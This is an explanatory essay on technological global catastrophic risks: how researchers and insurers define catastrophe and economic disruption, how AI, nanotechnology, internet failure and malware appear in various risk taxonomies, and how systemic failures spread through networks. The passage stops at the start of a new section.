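# Technological global catastrophic risks and how they could disrupt economic systems

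## What counts as a global catastrophe and as economic disruption

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that does severe harm to people across the world. Some possible causes are natural, such as asteroid impacts and very large volcanic eruptions. Others are technological: nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, artificial intelligence, malicious software, a long failure of the internet, and molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of building products with machines that place molecules with atomic precision. The technological risks interest insurers and economists as well as people who study human survival, because production, payments and trade depend on shared technical systems, and a fault in one can do damage far from where it began.

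The word "catastrophe" is used for events of very different sizes. An insurer may use it for a cyberattack that costs $10 billion and injures nobody, while a researcher who studies human extinction may use it for the death of 800 million people. Both uses are reasonable, but applying evidence about the smaller events to the larger ones requires a good deal of extra argument.

### Global catastrophic and existential risk

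*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) first defined the term, loosely, as a risk that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. An event that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion, such as a major earthquake, does not qualify. An event that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion, such as an influenza pandemic, does, even if some region of the world escapes. Bostrom and Cirkovic left the range in between vague and saw no need for a precise cut-off. By this definition, global catastrophes have happened many times, and their partial list includes the Black Death, the 1918 influenza, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward.

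The most common cut-off among later researchers is the death of at least 10% of the world's people, which *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) traces to a 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation. *Resetting the frame* (Rhodes, Baum and colleagues, 2016) used the same figure but added "or severe damage on a similar scale". With about 8 billion people alive, 10% means some 800 million deaths, which is 80 times the number Bostrom and Cirkovic considered sufficient.

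In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a joint briefing from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) describe global catastrophic risks as events that could lead to disaster beyond the combined power of governments and companies to control. Such an event could kill at least 10% of the world's people or alter humanity's future course, but humanity could still recover. They use "existential risk" for one that could cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse of society worldwide.

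Other writers define existential risk differently. Bostrom and Cirkovic include any permanent and drastic reduction in the quality of life, compared with what would otherwise have been possible, so a lasting worldwide tyranny could count. Congress chose a narrower definition in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, and the U.S. Code limits existential risk to the potential for human extinction. A collapse that leaves scattered survivors with no prospect of rebuilding is therefore existential for Stauffer and colleagues but not under American law. Definitions also differ on whether existential risks are a kind of global catastrophic risk. Bostrom and Cirkovic treat them as the worst part of that category, whereas the clause about recovery in the UN briefing, read literally, keeps the two separate. Anyone who adds up published probabilities has to check whether the figure for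 global catastrophic risk already includes existential risk.

Stauffer and colleagues call the 10% threshold arbitrary but keep it as shorthand for the scale they have in mind. They also report two criticisms of the definition, that it gives no period over which to count the deaths and that it overlooks wider damage to societies and ecosystems. The missing period matters a lot for slow harms, because a disaster that kills 800 million people in a year would strain hospitals, farms and governments very differently from one that kills them over a century.

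In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) use a higher threshold. They reserve "global catastrophic risk" for the loss of 25% of the world's people together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, and call a 10% loss with the same disruption "global decimation". They chose these numbers because a 10% loss has a historical precedent and a 25% loss does not, though they concede that both are partly arbitrary. The precedent usually cited is the Black Death, the best-documented candidate for a loss above 10%. Sundaram and Mani put its toll at more than half of the world's population, which looks too high because estimates of that size normally describe Europe.

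*Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024) quotes the American statute's definition of global catastrophic risk, which depends on whether events could "significantly harm or set back human civilization" and sets no death count. That wording is closer to what people worry about but much harder to apply. Two forecasters might give different chances of a "setback" because they expect different futures or because they define the word differently. A death count avoids the disagreement over definition, which is probably why the 10% figure has lasted.

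### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

A list of dangers describes only part of the risk. Disaster researchers divide risk into three parts, which Stauffer and colleagues define as follows.

- A *hazard* is a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage to property, or social and economic disruption.
- *Exposure* is the situation of people, buildings, factories and other assets that lie where the hazard can reach them.
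- *Vulnerability* is the set of conditions that make those people and assets more susceptible to harm.

In an earthquake, for example, the hazard is the shaking, which people cannot control. The exposure is the number of people who live near the fault, and the vulnerability is how likely their houses are to collapse. Because exposure and vulnerability vary, the same shaking can kill thousands of people in one city and almost nobody in another. Bostrom and Cirkovic observe that earthquakes would do little damage if everyone lived in tents or earthquake-proof buildings, or if people put their cities far from faults and coasts.

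The same distinction applies to technology. A flaw in a widely used program is a hazard, the computers that run the program are the exposure, and a hospital that cannot treat patients without those computers is vulnerable. A hospital with paper records and staff who have practised using them is just as exposed but much less vulnerable. Some researchers express risk as hazard times vulnerability, so there is no risk if either factor is zero. Kemp and colleagues add a fourth determinant, response, because what people do after the event can reduce or increase the harm.

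### The lower bar for macro-catastrophes

The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, a research group at the University of Cambridge's business school, works at a different scale. Its researchers wanted a list of threats that could disrupt international business, partly so that insurers could see where one event might produce claims on many kinds of policy at once. Coburn, Ralph and colleagues (2013), in *Cambridge System Shock Risk Framework*, use the term "macro-catastrophe" for an event with severe impacts on more than one continent. To decide which types of threat to include, they ask whether an event of that type has happened in the past 1,000 years, or could happen somewhere in the world with an annual likelihood above 0.1%, and whether its impacts within a single year would pass at least one of these thresholds:

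- **Human injury:** more than 1,000 people die, or more than 5,000 suffer injury or serious illness.
- **Disruption:** normal life and commercial productivity stop, to a substantial degree, for more than a week in a major region or nation or in one international business sector.
- **Cost:** the property and infrastructure destroyed would cost $10 billion to replace, or assets lose a similar amount of value.
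- **Economic impact:** at least one country loses at least 1% of its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces in a year.

An event only has to meet one threshold, so a cyber catastrophe can qualify through disruption or cost even if it injures nobody. Coburn and colleagues don't try to convert between deaths, dollars and weeks of disruption, but some of their thresholds are close to each other. If half of a country's economy stops for a week and firms never make up the lost work, the country loses half of one fifty-second of its annual output, or about 1%.

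These thresholds are low. The Cambridge list's $10 billion threshold is the amount Bostrom and Cirkovic gave as an example of damage too small to count as a global catastrophe. For a country with a GDP of $20 billion, the economic threshold is $200 million. The thresholds also apply to types of threat, so a type can qualify because of one bad event in a thousand years, even if most events of that type stay local. An insurer can therefore infer from the list that a threat deserves study, but learns very little from it about whether the threat could kill a large share of humanity.

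COVID-19 falls between the two scales. Stauffer and colleagues put its toll at 6 to 20 million people, or around 0.1% of the world's population, and conclude that a global catastrophe by the 10% standard would have to be at least 100 times larger. *World Health Statistics 2026*, the World Health Organization's annual data report, gives a somewhat higher toll. Countries reported 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths from 2020 to 2023, but total deaths in that period exceeded the number expected from past trends by 22.1 million. The second figure is higher because it includes deaths from unreported infections and from indirect causes such as disrupted health care.

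| Benchmark | Deaths | Share of the world's people |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge threshold (Coburn and colleagues) | more than 1,000 | 0.00001% |
| Too small to count (Bostrom and Cirkovic) | 10,000 | 0.0001% |
| COVID-19, reported deaths (WHO) | 7.0 million | 0.1% |
| Large enough to count (Bostrom and Cirkovic) | 10 million | 0.1% |
| COVID-19, excess deaths (WHO) | 22.1 million | 0.3% |
| 1918 influenza, highest estimate (Sundaram and Mani) | 100 million | 5.4% at the time |
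| Usual threshold | 800 million | 10% |
| Higher threshold (Kemp and colleagues) | 2 billion | 25% |

WHO estimates that excess deaths reached 10.4 million in 2021 alone, about ten thousand times the Cambridge minimum. Over four years, the COVID-19 pandemic passed Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold of 10 million deaths by excess deaths, but not by reported deaths. It fell far short of killing 10% of humanity, by a factor of about 36 using excess deaths and 114 using reported deaths. Even the 1918 influenza killed only a little over 5% of humanity by the highest estimate.

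### Three meanings of economic disruption

"Economic disruption" has a similar problem, and here the differences are in kind as well as in size.

The most familiar meaning of economic disruption is **lost output**, the difference between what an economy produces after a shock and what it would have produced without one, added up until the economy recovers. Suppose a country on course to produce $1 trillion a year produces $950 billion in the year of the shock and $980 billion in the next, then recovers fully. It has lost $70 billion, or 7% of a normal year's output. People lose jobs and firms close, but the economy keeps producing most of what it produced before.

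**Lost function** means that a particular service stops, such as payments, electricity, communications or a shipping route. Engineers measure it by hours of outage and number of users affected. Its monetary value can be misleading. For example, a payment network's share of GDP is a poor guide to how its failure would affect shops, because its fees are tiny compared with the sales that pass through it. The harm depends largely on what people can use instead. When the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal for six days in March 2021, other ships could wait or sail around Africa. Goods arrived late and trade lost billions of dollars, but most of the cargo arrived.

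The most serious meaning is **loss of basic needs**, a collapse that leaves people without food or water and can lead to mass deaths. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for global catastrophic risk management list these needs as food, water, shelter, basic communications, sanitation and health services, and public safety. Kemp and colleagues describe the political side of such an event, which they call societal collapse: states fail or fragment, and the loss of capital is fairly rapid, large and enduring.

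GDP is a poor measure for telling a global catastrophe from economic disruption, because it weighs things by price. A 10% fall might consist of cancelled holidays and postponed car purchases. GDP can also miss the worst cases. If a famine killed 10 million people who each produced $500 worth of goods a year, the direct loss of output would be $5 billion a year. That is half the Cambridge threshold for cost, but the death toll would make the famine a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Cirkovic's definition.

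### From lost output to loss of basic needs

An economy can lose a large share of its output while people still have food and water. In 2020 governments closed shops, schools and borders, and output fell steeply across most of the world, but farms, waterworks and power stations mostly kept working. The financial crisis of 2007–2008, which Kemp and colleagues cite as a case of failure spreading across countries and systems, also greatly reduced output without shutting down the water supply in the countries where it began. Several other things have to go wrong before a loss of output leaves people without food or water.

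1. The shock has to reach a function on which basic needs depend. Advertising can stop for a month without anyone going thirsty, but a city's water pumps need electricity, and its food shops need fuel, deliveries and some way to pay suppliers.
2. The outage has to outlast stocks and substitutes. A waterworks with a generator can keep pumping until the diesel runs out, and a town with food in its warehouses has some days or weeks in which to arrange something else.
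3. Repair has to fail, or take too long. This becomes more likely when the outage has also taken away what the repair crews need, such as telephones, spare parts or power.
4. Help from elsewhere has to fall short. A region in trouble can normally draw on its neighbours, unless they have the same trouble or close their borders.
5. Governments and markets have to fail at improvising. Officials can ration food, requisition lorries and drop rules that get in the way, and people find workarounds that no plan contains. Research on feeding people without industry is an attempt to prepare such workarounds in advance.

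The history of famine gives some support to this emphasis on institutions, since a failed harvest alone is seldom enough to cause a famine. Bostrom and Cirkovic note that famine may once have been mainly a natural risk, but that modern famines tend to follow market failures, wars and social breakdown.

Researchers who write about much worse outcomes build their scenarios in a similar way. Sundaram and Mani describe a framework by Tonn and Stiefel (2013) for scenarios of human extinction. Its worked example starts with an economic shock, the destruction of the world's oil resources. Food and health systems then collapse, and starvation and pandemics cut the population. Civilisation loses its technological base, and the survivors separate into enclaves. They cannot adapt, and natural disasters eventually kill them. Tonn and Stiefel require every such scenario to state how people adapt to each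 event, and every stage to meet tests of plausibility.

A shock severe enough to meet one of the five conditions may go most of the way to meeting the others, so the number of steps should not be too reassuring. If each condition had a one-in-ten chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have a chance of one in 100,000, but that calculation assumes the odds stay at one in ten however severe the shock is. A power failure across a continent drains fuel stocks, cuts off repair crews' phones and disables neighbouring grids at the same time. Kemp and colleagues use the term "societal fragility" for the potential of smaller damages to spiral this way. The likelihood of such a spiral depends on how much the pumps, phones, fuel depots and neighbouring grids have in common.

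## How artificial intelligence, nanotechnology, internet failure and malware are classified

Several research groups and international bodies have published lists of hazards that could cause very large disasters. How a list defines and groups its entries usually depends on who will use it. An insurer wants to know which policies it would have to pay out on, whereas a researcher who studies human survival wants to know which events could end civilisation. Artificial intelligence (AI), nanotechnology, internet failure and malware (software written to do harm) therefore appear in different places on different lists.

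No list described here has entries for all four side by side. The closest is the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Cambridge Taxonomy of Business Risks* (2019), a checklist for companies that has separate entries for AI, malware and internet failure but none for nanotechnology. Pamlin and Armstrong's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015) lists AI and nanotechnology next to each other but has no entry for malware or internet failure.

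### The Cambridge taxonomies

Coburn and colleagues sorted threats by cause, grouping those in which they saw "causal similarity", rather than by the systems they affect, the way they do harm or how long the effects last. Earthquakes and volcanic eruptions share a category because both come from geological processes, while an influenza pandemic belongs in another because it comes from a mutating virus. They sorted by cause to simplify the statistics. If two categories have very different causes, an analyst can treat them as roughly independent, meaning that an event in one does not change the chance of an event in the other, and independent events are much easier to combine in a calculation.

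Most of the threats on the 2013 list came from the historical record. Coburn and colleagues read chronologies of political and social events back to the year 1000, along with catalogues of disasters, and noted the cause of each sufficiently disruptive event. They also accepted near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that nuclear war is a threat, and hypotheses that scientists seriously debated and that had a body of evidence behind them. Their main examples of these hypotheses concern abrupt climate change.

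Their category of technological catastrophe has five types:

- **Nuclear meltdown**, such as Chernobyl in 1986.
- **Industrial accident**, such as the release of toxic gas at Bhopal.
- **Infrastructure failure**, meaning blackouts and other system failures that result from accidents and technical breakdowns.
- **Technological accident**, in which a new technology turns out to have unexpected effects and causes disruption or harm. The examples include the drug thalidomide and the pesticide DDT.
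- **Cyber-catastrophe**, in which viruses, hacking or similar attacks destabilise computer networks. The examples include the "I Love You" virus of 2000 and the SQL Slammer worm of 2003.

Malware belongs under cyber-catastrophe, but the category of an internet failure depends on its cause. The failure would be a cyber-catastrophe if a virus brought the network down and an infrastructure failure if equipment broke. A solar storm that damaged communications would not be a technological catastrophe, because Coburn and colleagues group solar storms with meteorites as threats from outside the Earth's atmosphere.

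The classification does not name AI or nanotechnology. The closest type is technological accident, but the examples given are drugs and chemicals, and a deliberate attack with an AI weapon would belong under war or terrorism. A method that starts from past disasters will tend to miss technologies that have not yet caused one.

Some reviewers of the list thought that technological catastrophe belonged with malevolent causes. Coburn and colleagues answered that most major technological catastrophes had been accidents. This answer works well for meltdowns and explosions but not for cyber-catastrophe, where every example they give is an attack, a theft or malicious software.

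*A Taxonomy of Threats for Complex Risk Management* (Coburn, Bowman and colleagues, 2014) rearranged the list into 5 classes, 11 families and 55 types, but kept the same five technological types.

The 2019 taxonomy has a different purpose, which is to cover anything that could threaten a company's business plan. To build it, researchers at the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies examined the risks that companies declare in their annual reports and the actual causes of corporate distress. The taxonomy has 175 types of risk, grouped into 37 families and six classes: financial, geopolitical, technology, environmental, social and governance. The technology class has four families: disruptive technology, cyber, critical infrastructure and industrial accident.

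AI is in the disruptive technology family, alongside e-commerce, drones and blockchain. The definition mainly covers a company that fails to adopt AI and so loses growth and customers, although it also mentions misconfiguration and job losses. Pamlin and Armstrong instead use "AI" to mean machines so intelligent that neither their makers nor a regulator could control them. Knowing the probability of the first kind of event would not help us estimate the probability of the second.

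The cyber family has separate types for contagious malware, cloud outage and internet failure. Internet failure covers only disruption of the submarine cables that carry traffic between continents, so a software fault in the systems that direct internet traffic would not count, even if users lost the same services. The Centre defines cyber risk in terms of external attacks, but an operator's mistake can cause a cloud outage, and a ship's anchor can break a cable. None of the 31 types in the technology class mentions nanotechnology.

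Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Cambridge Taxonomy of Digital Technology Risk* (2025) keeps the six classes but fills them with 139 types that all concern digital technology. This changes the position of the four hazards quite a lot:

- AI is no longer a single type and appears as a cause in several classes. Under financial risks, for example, trading software that follows trends makes market swings more extreme. Under geopolitical risks, automated weapons make wars easier to start and to prolong, and under food security, an AI system sends food to the wrong places.
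- Malware loses its own entry. The cyber family now has three broad types, which describe how automation, larger data centres and greater connectivity leave companies more open to attack.
- Intercontinental cables move to critical infrastructure, together with data centres, servers and power plants.
- Nanotechnology appears in the introduction as one of the technologies that create new industries and markets, but no type in the technology class names it.

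The Centre also removed the family of space risks, including solar storms. This is odd for a taxonomy of digital risk, because Stauffer and colleagues warn that solar flares could disrupt communications networks over a wide area.

The 2025 version is better than its predecessor at showing how many ways AI can affect an economy, but it is worse as a list of events. Many of its entries are trends, such as a higher return on capital than on labour, and a few are benefits, such as higher productivity. An insurer can ask how likely a cloud outage is next year, but it is hard to say what would count as "higher returns on capital" happening next year.

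### Lists of global threats

Pamlin and Armstrong wrote their list for the Global Challenges Foundation, which campaigns for action on global risks. They looked for risks with what they call infinite impact, meaning that civilisation collapses and never recovers, or that every human dies. They searched the academic literature for risks that some estimate linked to such an outcome, and kept those whose probability or impact people could influence. They then compared the result with the priorities of leading organisations and discussed it at two workshops, one with risk experts in Oxford and one with financial experts in London. They could also exclude a risk if another entry already covered it.

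The twelve risks that remained are in four groups. Current risks come from present economic and technological development. Exogenic risks, such as asteroid impacts, have a basic probability that people cannot change. The only global policy risk is bad future global governance. The emerging risks are synthetic biology, nanotechnology, AI and "unknown consequences". Pamlin and Armstrong expect emerging technologies to help with some current risks and create new ones. By nanotechnology they mean molecular manufacturing, and they worry mainly that it could let small groups build large arsenals, possibly including nuclear bombs.

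Workshop participants added one risk to the draft list, global system collapse, and removed none. Pamlin and Armstrong define it as an economic or societal collapse on a global scale and class it as a current risk. They explain that a network can fail as a whole even when each part is reliable. A severe enough malware attack or long internet failure would presumably come under this heading. Many other events would too, because global system collapse is an outcome, while most of the risks on the list are causes. For example, a nuclear war or a pandemic could also cause the world economy to collapse.

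Stauffer and colleagues started from a list that already existed. The *Hazard Information Profiles*, a catalogue from the UN disaster office and the International Science Council, described 302 hazards, of which 53 were technological. The researchers sent a survey to specialists in each type of hazard, asking which ones could escalate into a global catastrophe, and used 254 of the responses. For each hazard they calculated the share of respondents who thought it could escalate. All 26 people who gave a view on international armed conflict said yes, so agreement was 100%. On flash floods 38 said yes and 39 said no, which is 49%. The researchers dropped hazards with fewer than five responses and selected the ten with the highest agreement:

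- volcanic gases and aerosols
- deadly pandemics
- antimicrobial resistance
- harmful algal blooms
- nuclear weapons and the nuclear winter that could follow their use, when smoke blocks the sun
- materials that give off harmful radiation
- infrastructure disruption
- weaknesses in the internet of things (everyday objects and machines with a network connection)
- international armed conflict
- environmental degradation from conflict

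The survey measured consensus, not severity or probability. Under the selection rule, a hazard with five yes votes out of five would come ahead of one with 70 out of 77. I would not conclude from the list that harmful algal blooms are more dangerous than the hazards that were left out, and Stauffer and colleagues say that its order is not a ranking.

This study covers internet failure well, because its entry for infrastructure disruption is mostly about the internet and communications networks. It classifies malware both as a cause of such disruption, along with broken components, human error and power failure, and as a form of attack on the internet of things.

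AI could not be in the top ten because it was not among the 302 hazards in the catalogue. Respondents pointed out that AI and climate change were missing. Stauffer and colleagues suggest that the two were probably left out because each groups together many hazards or is still emerging. They describe AI as a "transformative process" that could make other hazards, exposures and vulnerabilities worse, but also call it an existential risk in its own right. The UN office was revising the catalogue at the time, and they proposed that the revision take the finding into account. Nanotechnology is neither in the top ten nor one of the two that respondents said were missing.

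The World Economic Forum uses expert opinion more directly. According to Coburn and colleagues, it has published an annual review of global risks since 2005, based on a survey of people in industry, government and academia. The 2013 review classified risks as economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Coburn and colleagues found the review useful as a guide to how perceptions change. A risk can rise in such a survey because it has become more dangerous or because it has been in the news.

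In one project, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, chose five leading threats. One was the disruption of critical infrastructure by a cyber attack. This entry combines a cause and an outcome, so it leaves out accidental disruption.

### Critical systems, spread and prevention

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) describes a catastrophe by answering three questions about it, rather than assigning each hazard to a single category.

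1. Which critical system fails? A critical system is one whose disturbance, beyond some limit, could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Examples run from the climate and the cells of the body up to food supply, health care and utilities.
2. How does the failure spread around the world? Wind and ocean currents can carry dust and toxins, and transport and communication networks can carry much else. Some threats also copy themselves. Avin and colleagues call these replicators, and they may be biological (a virus), digital (a computer worm) or cultural (an ideology).
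3. Why did people fail to prevent or limit it? The failure may lie with individuals who misjudge a risk, with an institution that has bad incentives or too few staff, or with weak cooperation between countries.

An asteroid impact, for instance, could become a global catastrophe because nobody could deflect the asteroid, dust spread through the atmosphere, and the loss of sunlight ruined the food supply.

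Avin and colleagues apply the first two questions to eight scenarios, one of which is weaponised AI. Nanotechnology, malware and internet failure are not among them. The researchers do discuss malware when explaining how failures spread, because a worm could make a cyber attack travel faster and further. They say such an attack could shut down health and security systems and disrupt mines and power plants.

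This approach is useful because it shows what different hazards have in common. Asteroids, very large volcanic eruptions and nuclear war have unrelated causes, but all three could block sunlight for years. A government that prepared to produce food with little sunlight would be better protected against each. Similarly, digital systems can fail through error or malice, and Avin and colleagues want to protect them from both.

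The drawback of this classification is its complexity. They left the third question off their chart because it splits every scenario into many smaller ones. A pandemic that follows years of neglected veterinary surveillance and one that escapes from a laboratory are the same scenario on the chart, but a government would prevent them in quite different ways. They also acknowledge that the critical systems overlap. They chose the eight scenarios partly for their familiarity, so the absence of nanotechnology is not evidence that they considered and rejected it.

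| Scheme | AI | Nanotechnology | Internet failure | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coburn and colleagues, 2013 | not named | not named | depends on the cause | cyber-catastrophe |
| Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, 2019 | disruptive technology | not in the technology class | cyber (submarine cables only) | cyber |
| Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, 2025 | several classes | named as a source of new markets | critical infrastructure (cables) | cyber, without its own entry |
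| Pamlin and Armstrong | emerging risk | emerging risk | no entry | no entry |
| Stauffer and colleagues | missing from the catalogue | not selected | infrastructure disruption | a cause of infrastructure disruption |
| Avin and colleagues | one scenario (weaponised AI) | no scenario | no scenario | a means of spread |

### Example: a worm that takes down a cloud provider

Suppose a worm, a program that copies itself between computers without anyone's help, gets into a large cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power and storage. The worm erases data on the provider's servers. For a week, shops cannot take card payments and hospitals cannot open patients' records.

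On the 2013 Cambridge list, a worm that cuts off a provider's services to shops and hospitals for a week is a cyber-catastrophe. If the provider's own engineers caused the same outage by installing a faulty update, it would be an infrastructure failure.

A worm that takes down a cloud provider fits two types in the 2019 taxonomy, contagious malware and cloud outage. The Centre assigned each type of risk to only one family to avoid repetition, but one event can still match two types. Sorted strictly by cause, the event would be classed as malware. A risk manager at a shop that uses the provider, who knows only that it is down, would look under cloud outage. If a foreign government wrote the worm, the event could also belong in the geopolitical class. In the 2025 version, the attack belongs under cyber, but if it stopped a food distributor's automated warehouses, the resulting shortage would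 come under food security.

Stauffer and colleagues would classify the infrastructure disruption as the hazard and the worm as its cause. Pamlin and Armstrong would have no category for a week without card payments unless it set off a far larger collapse.

Avin and colleagues' scheme would need a longer description of the worm. The systems that fail are payments and health care, and the failure spreads through a digital replicator on a shared network. Prevention may have failed because the provider left a known flaw unrepaired, the hospitals had no backup, and no regulator required one. For the faulty update, the description of the spread would change, but most of the rest would stay the same. This makes the scheme more useful to someone designing a backup for card payments, because the backup has to work in both cases.

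### Overlapping classes and their probabilities

Artificial intelligence, nanotechnology, internet failure and malware are hard to classify together because they are different kinds of thing. AI and nanotechnology are broad technologies with many uses, some of them protective. Malware is a means of doing harm, and internet failure is an outcome that malware, a ship's anchor or a solar storm can cause. If criminals used an AI system to write a worm that cut off internet access across a continent, an analyst could classify the event under AI, malware or internet failure.

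This makes it a mistake to add up the probabilities of the classes. Suppose that in any year there is a 2% chance of a severe malware attack and a 3% chance of a severe cloud outage. The sum is 5%. But if half of all severe malware attacks work by taking down a cloud provider, then 1 percentage point is in both figures, and the chance of at least one such event is 2% + 3% − 1% = 4%. In general, for any two events A and B:

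P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If the attack and the outage were independent, the last term would be only 2% × 3% = 0.06%, and the simple sum would be nearly right.

Assuming independence causes a much larger error, in the opposite direction, in the chance that both happen in the same year. It gives a chance of 0.06%, or about once in 1,700 years, whereas the chance with the overlap is 1%, or once in 100 years. An insurer that covered both and assumed independence would set aside far too little money for a year in which both led to claims.

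Coburn and colleagues assume independence only between their main categories, and only for the event that starts a catastrophe. They treat separately how one category can trigger another. Malware and cloud outage are in the same family of the later taxonomy, so their overlap does not contradict that assumption. But these hazards also depend on hazards in other main categories. For example, a war between states makes destructive malware more likely, so geopolitical conflict and cyber-catastrophe are not independent.

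Coburn and colleagues have more than 50 types of threat and want a scenario for each with a 1% chance of occurring per year. If the types were independent, they say, a company should expect to deal with one of these scenarios about every two years. The average would be the same without independence, since 50 times 1% is one half, but the scenarios would tend to cluster, with longer gaps between clusters. If some events counted under two types, there would also be fewer separate events.

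The total also depends on how finely the editors divide the list. In the 2014 revision, each of the 11 families has exactly five types, which suggests the editors chose the number for tidiness. Splitting malware into programs that lock files for ransom and programs that erase them would add another 1% scenario to the list without changing the danger.

Sorting by cause is still useful to insurers and planners. Traditional insurance policies name the perils they cover, so the cause of a loss often decides whether the insurer has to pay. Many policies exclude war, for instance, so payment can depend on whether criminals or an army released the worm. Coburn and colleagues intend their scenarios partly for checking this kind of policy wording. Planners need to know causes because prevention usually acts on them. Repairing software flaws, for example, stops worms but doesn't protect submarine cables.

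A list of causes can also help companies notice risks they have overlooked. When the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies compared the risks in companies' annual reports with the causes of corporate distress, technology accounted for a larger share of the causes than of the reported risks. The comparison covers corporate distress rather than global catastrophes, but it suggests that managers' own lists are incomplete.

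An analyst can keep the checklist and avoid double counting by entering each scenario once, under whatever started it, and tracing the damage from there. The worm would be one entry under malware, with the cloud outage as its first consequence. For AI and nanotechnology, the analyst first has to name an event, such as a crash caused by trading software or an attack with a particular weapon, because nobody can estimate the chance of "AI" in a given year.

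## What makes a hazard system-wide

A worm that takes down a cloud provider may do no further harm, or it may also stop payments, hospitals and warehouses, depending mostly on how the services rely on each other. Helbing (2013), in *Globally networked risks and how to respond*, defines systemic risk as the risk of failures that are not statistically independent, because one component's failure makes others more likely to fail. The possible damage then depends largely on the size of the network, even if the initial fault is tiny. Lucas, Renn and Jaeger (2018), in *Systemic Risks*, similarly describe a contagion that lets a seemingly harmless local event bring down a whole system.

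A local failure can become system-wide in at least five ways. The hazard may copy itself, many units may share the same flaw, a failure may pass along a chain of dependencies, a service without substitutes may stop, or people may lose confidence. Large disasters often combine several of these mechanisms, but each mechanism calls for different protection. For example, a firewall that blocks a computer worm doesn't help a company whose only supplier has closed.

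### Self-propagation

An epidemic or a computer worm starts with a single infection and spreads through contact with susceptible people or machines. It stops when it runs out of them or when somebody blocks the contact. Whether it grows or dies out depends on R, the average number of new infections that each infection causes. If R is 2, one infection leads to 1,024 new ones in the tenth round. If R is 0.8, an outbreak that starts with one case ends after an average total of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 cases.

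Protection therefore only needs to make a share 1 − 1/R of the population immune, which is half if R is 2 and 80% if R is 5. A computer is usually immune to a worm once its owner has repaired the flaw the worm uses. Owners have to make most of these repairs in advance because, as Helbing points out, strongly connected systems can change faster than people can react.

### Common-mode failure

In a common-mode failure, many units fail at the same time because they share a component, supplier or flaw, so the failure doesn't have to spread from one unit to another. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024; first published 2018) gives several examples: security flaws in processor chips that most computers use, national electricity grids built to a uniform design, and staple crops so alike that one engineered disease could attack them everywhere. A faulty software update can have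 the same effect, as the security company CrowdStrike's did in 2024, and firms that rely on the same few AI suppliers are similarly exposed.

Averages don't show the danger of many firms failing at once. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of an outage this year. The expected number of outages is 10, whether the firms fail independently or all rely on one provider.

| Arrangement | Expected outages | Standard deviation | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
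|---|---|---|---|
| Independent firms | 10 | about 3 | 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰ |
| Ten independent providers, 100 firms each | 10 | about 31 | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| One provider | 10 | about 99 | 1 in 100 |

If 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of an outage in a given year, and their outages are independent, most years will have between 4 and 16 outages. If all the firms instead rely on one provider with the same 1% chance of failing, they will all lose service together about once a century. Dividing them among ten providers that fail independently makes it almost impossible for all 1,000 to lose service in the same year, but it raises the chance that at least one provider fails to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10% a year. This protection disappears if the ten providers all run the same flawed software.

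Even a weak connection matters when there are many firms. If n firms each fail with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two firms' outages, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is:

np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

A correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from about 3 to about 10. Someone comparing two firms at a time would probably not notice a correlation that small.

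Sharing a provider may still be sensible. If 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of an outage in a given year, and all switch to a specialist with a 0.1% chance of failing, the expected number of outages falls from 10 to 1. However, there is now a 0.1% chance each year that all 1,000 firms have an outage at once. Sharing is worse overall only if 1,000 simultaneous outages do much more harm than 1,000 separate ones. For card payments they probably would, because a customer could not go to the shop next door instead.

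Operators can protect against a shared flaw by using a variety of systems, since a backup helps only if it lacks the flaw. Failing that, they can at least install each update on a few machines first, so that they can find a fault before it reaches the rest.

### Cascades and the loss of hubs

A cascade begins when one unit fails and others cannot work without it. The failure spreads along the links between units and stops where a unit has reserves, a second supplier or a way to disconnect. Its spread therefore depends on how the links are arranged, which physicists have studied by deleting points from simulated networks.

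*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two networks with 10,000 nodes (points) and 20,000 links each. In one, the links were random, so most nodes had around four. In the other, a scale-free network, most nodes had few links and a small number of hubs had very many. The researchers measured the average number of steps from one node to another.

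Deleting 5% of the nodes at random made no difference to the scale-free network, because a random fault nearly always hits a node with few links. Deleting the 5% with the most links doubled the average path length between nodes. Once about 18% of all nodes had been deleted, starting with the best connected, the network broke into small pieces.

Albert and colleagues then ran the same test on a map of the internet, which showed 6,209 separately run networks and the connections between them. Removing 2.5% of the networks at random did not change the path length, but removing the 2.5% with the most connections, about 155 networks, more than tripled it. When around 3% were removed in this way, the map broke into disconnected pieces.

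This became one of the best-known results in network science, but *Network Robustness Revisited* (2022) notes that its caveats have had much less attention. For example, *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs*, a 2005 critique, argues that an uneven distribution of links guarantees that some nodes have many links, but not that those nodes keep the network connected. A router (a machine that directs internet traffic) may have many links because it serves thousands of homes at the edge of the network. Its failure would cut off those homes and almost nobody else. The internet map also left out capacity and repair, so the 3% figure describes the map but poorly predicts what an attacker could achieve.

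### Networks that depend on each other

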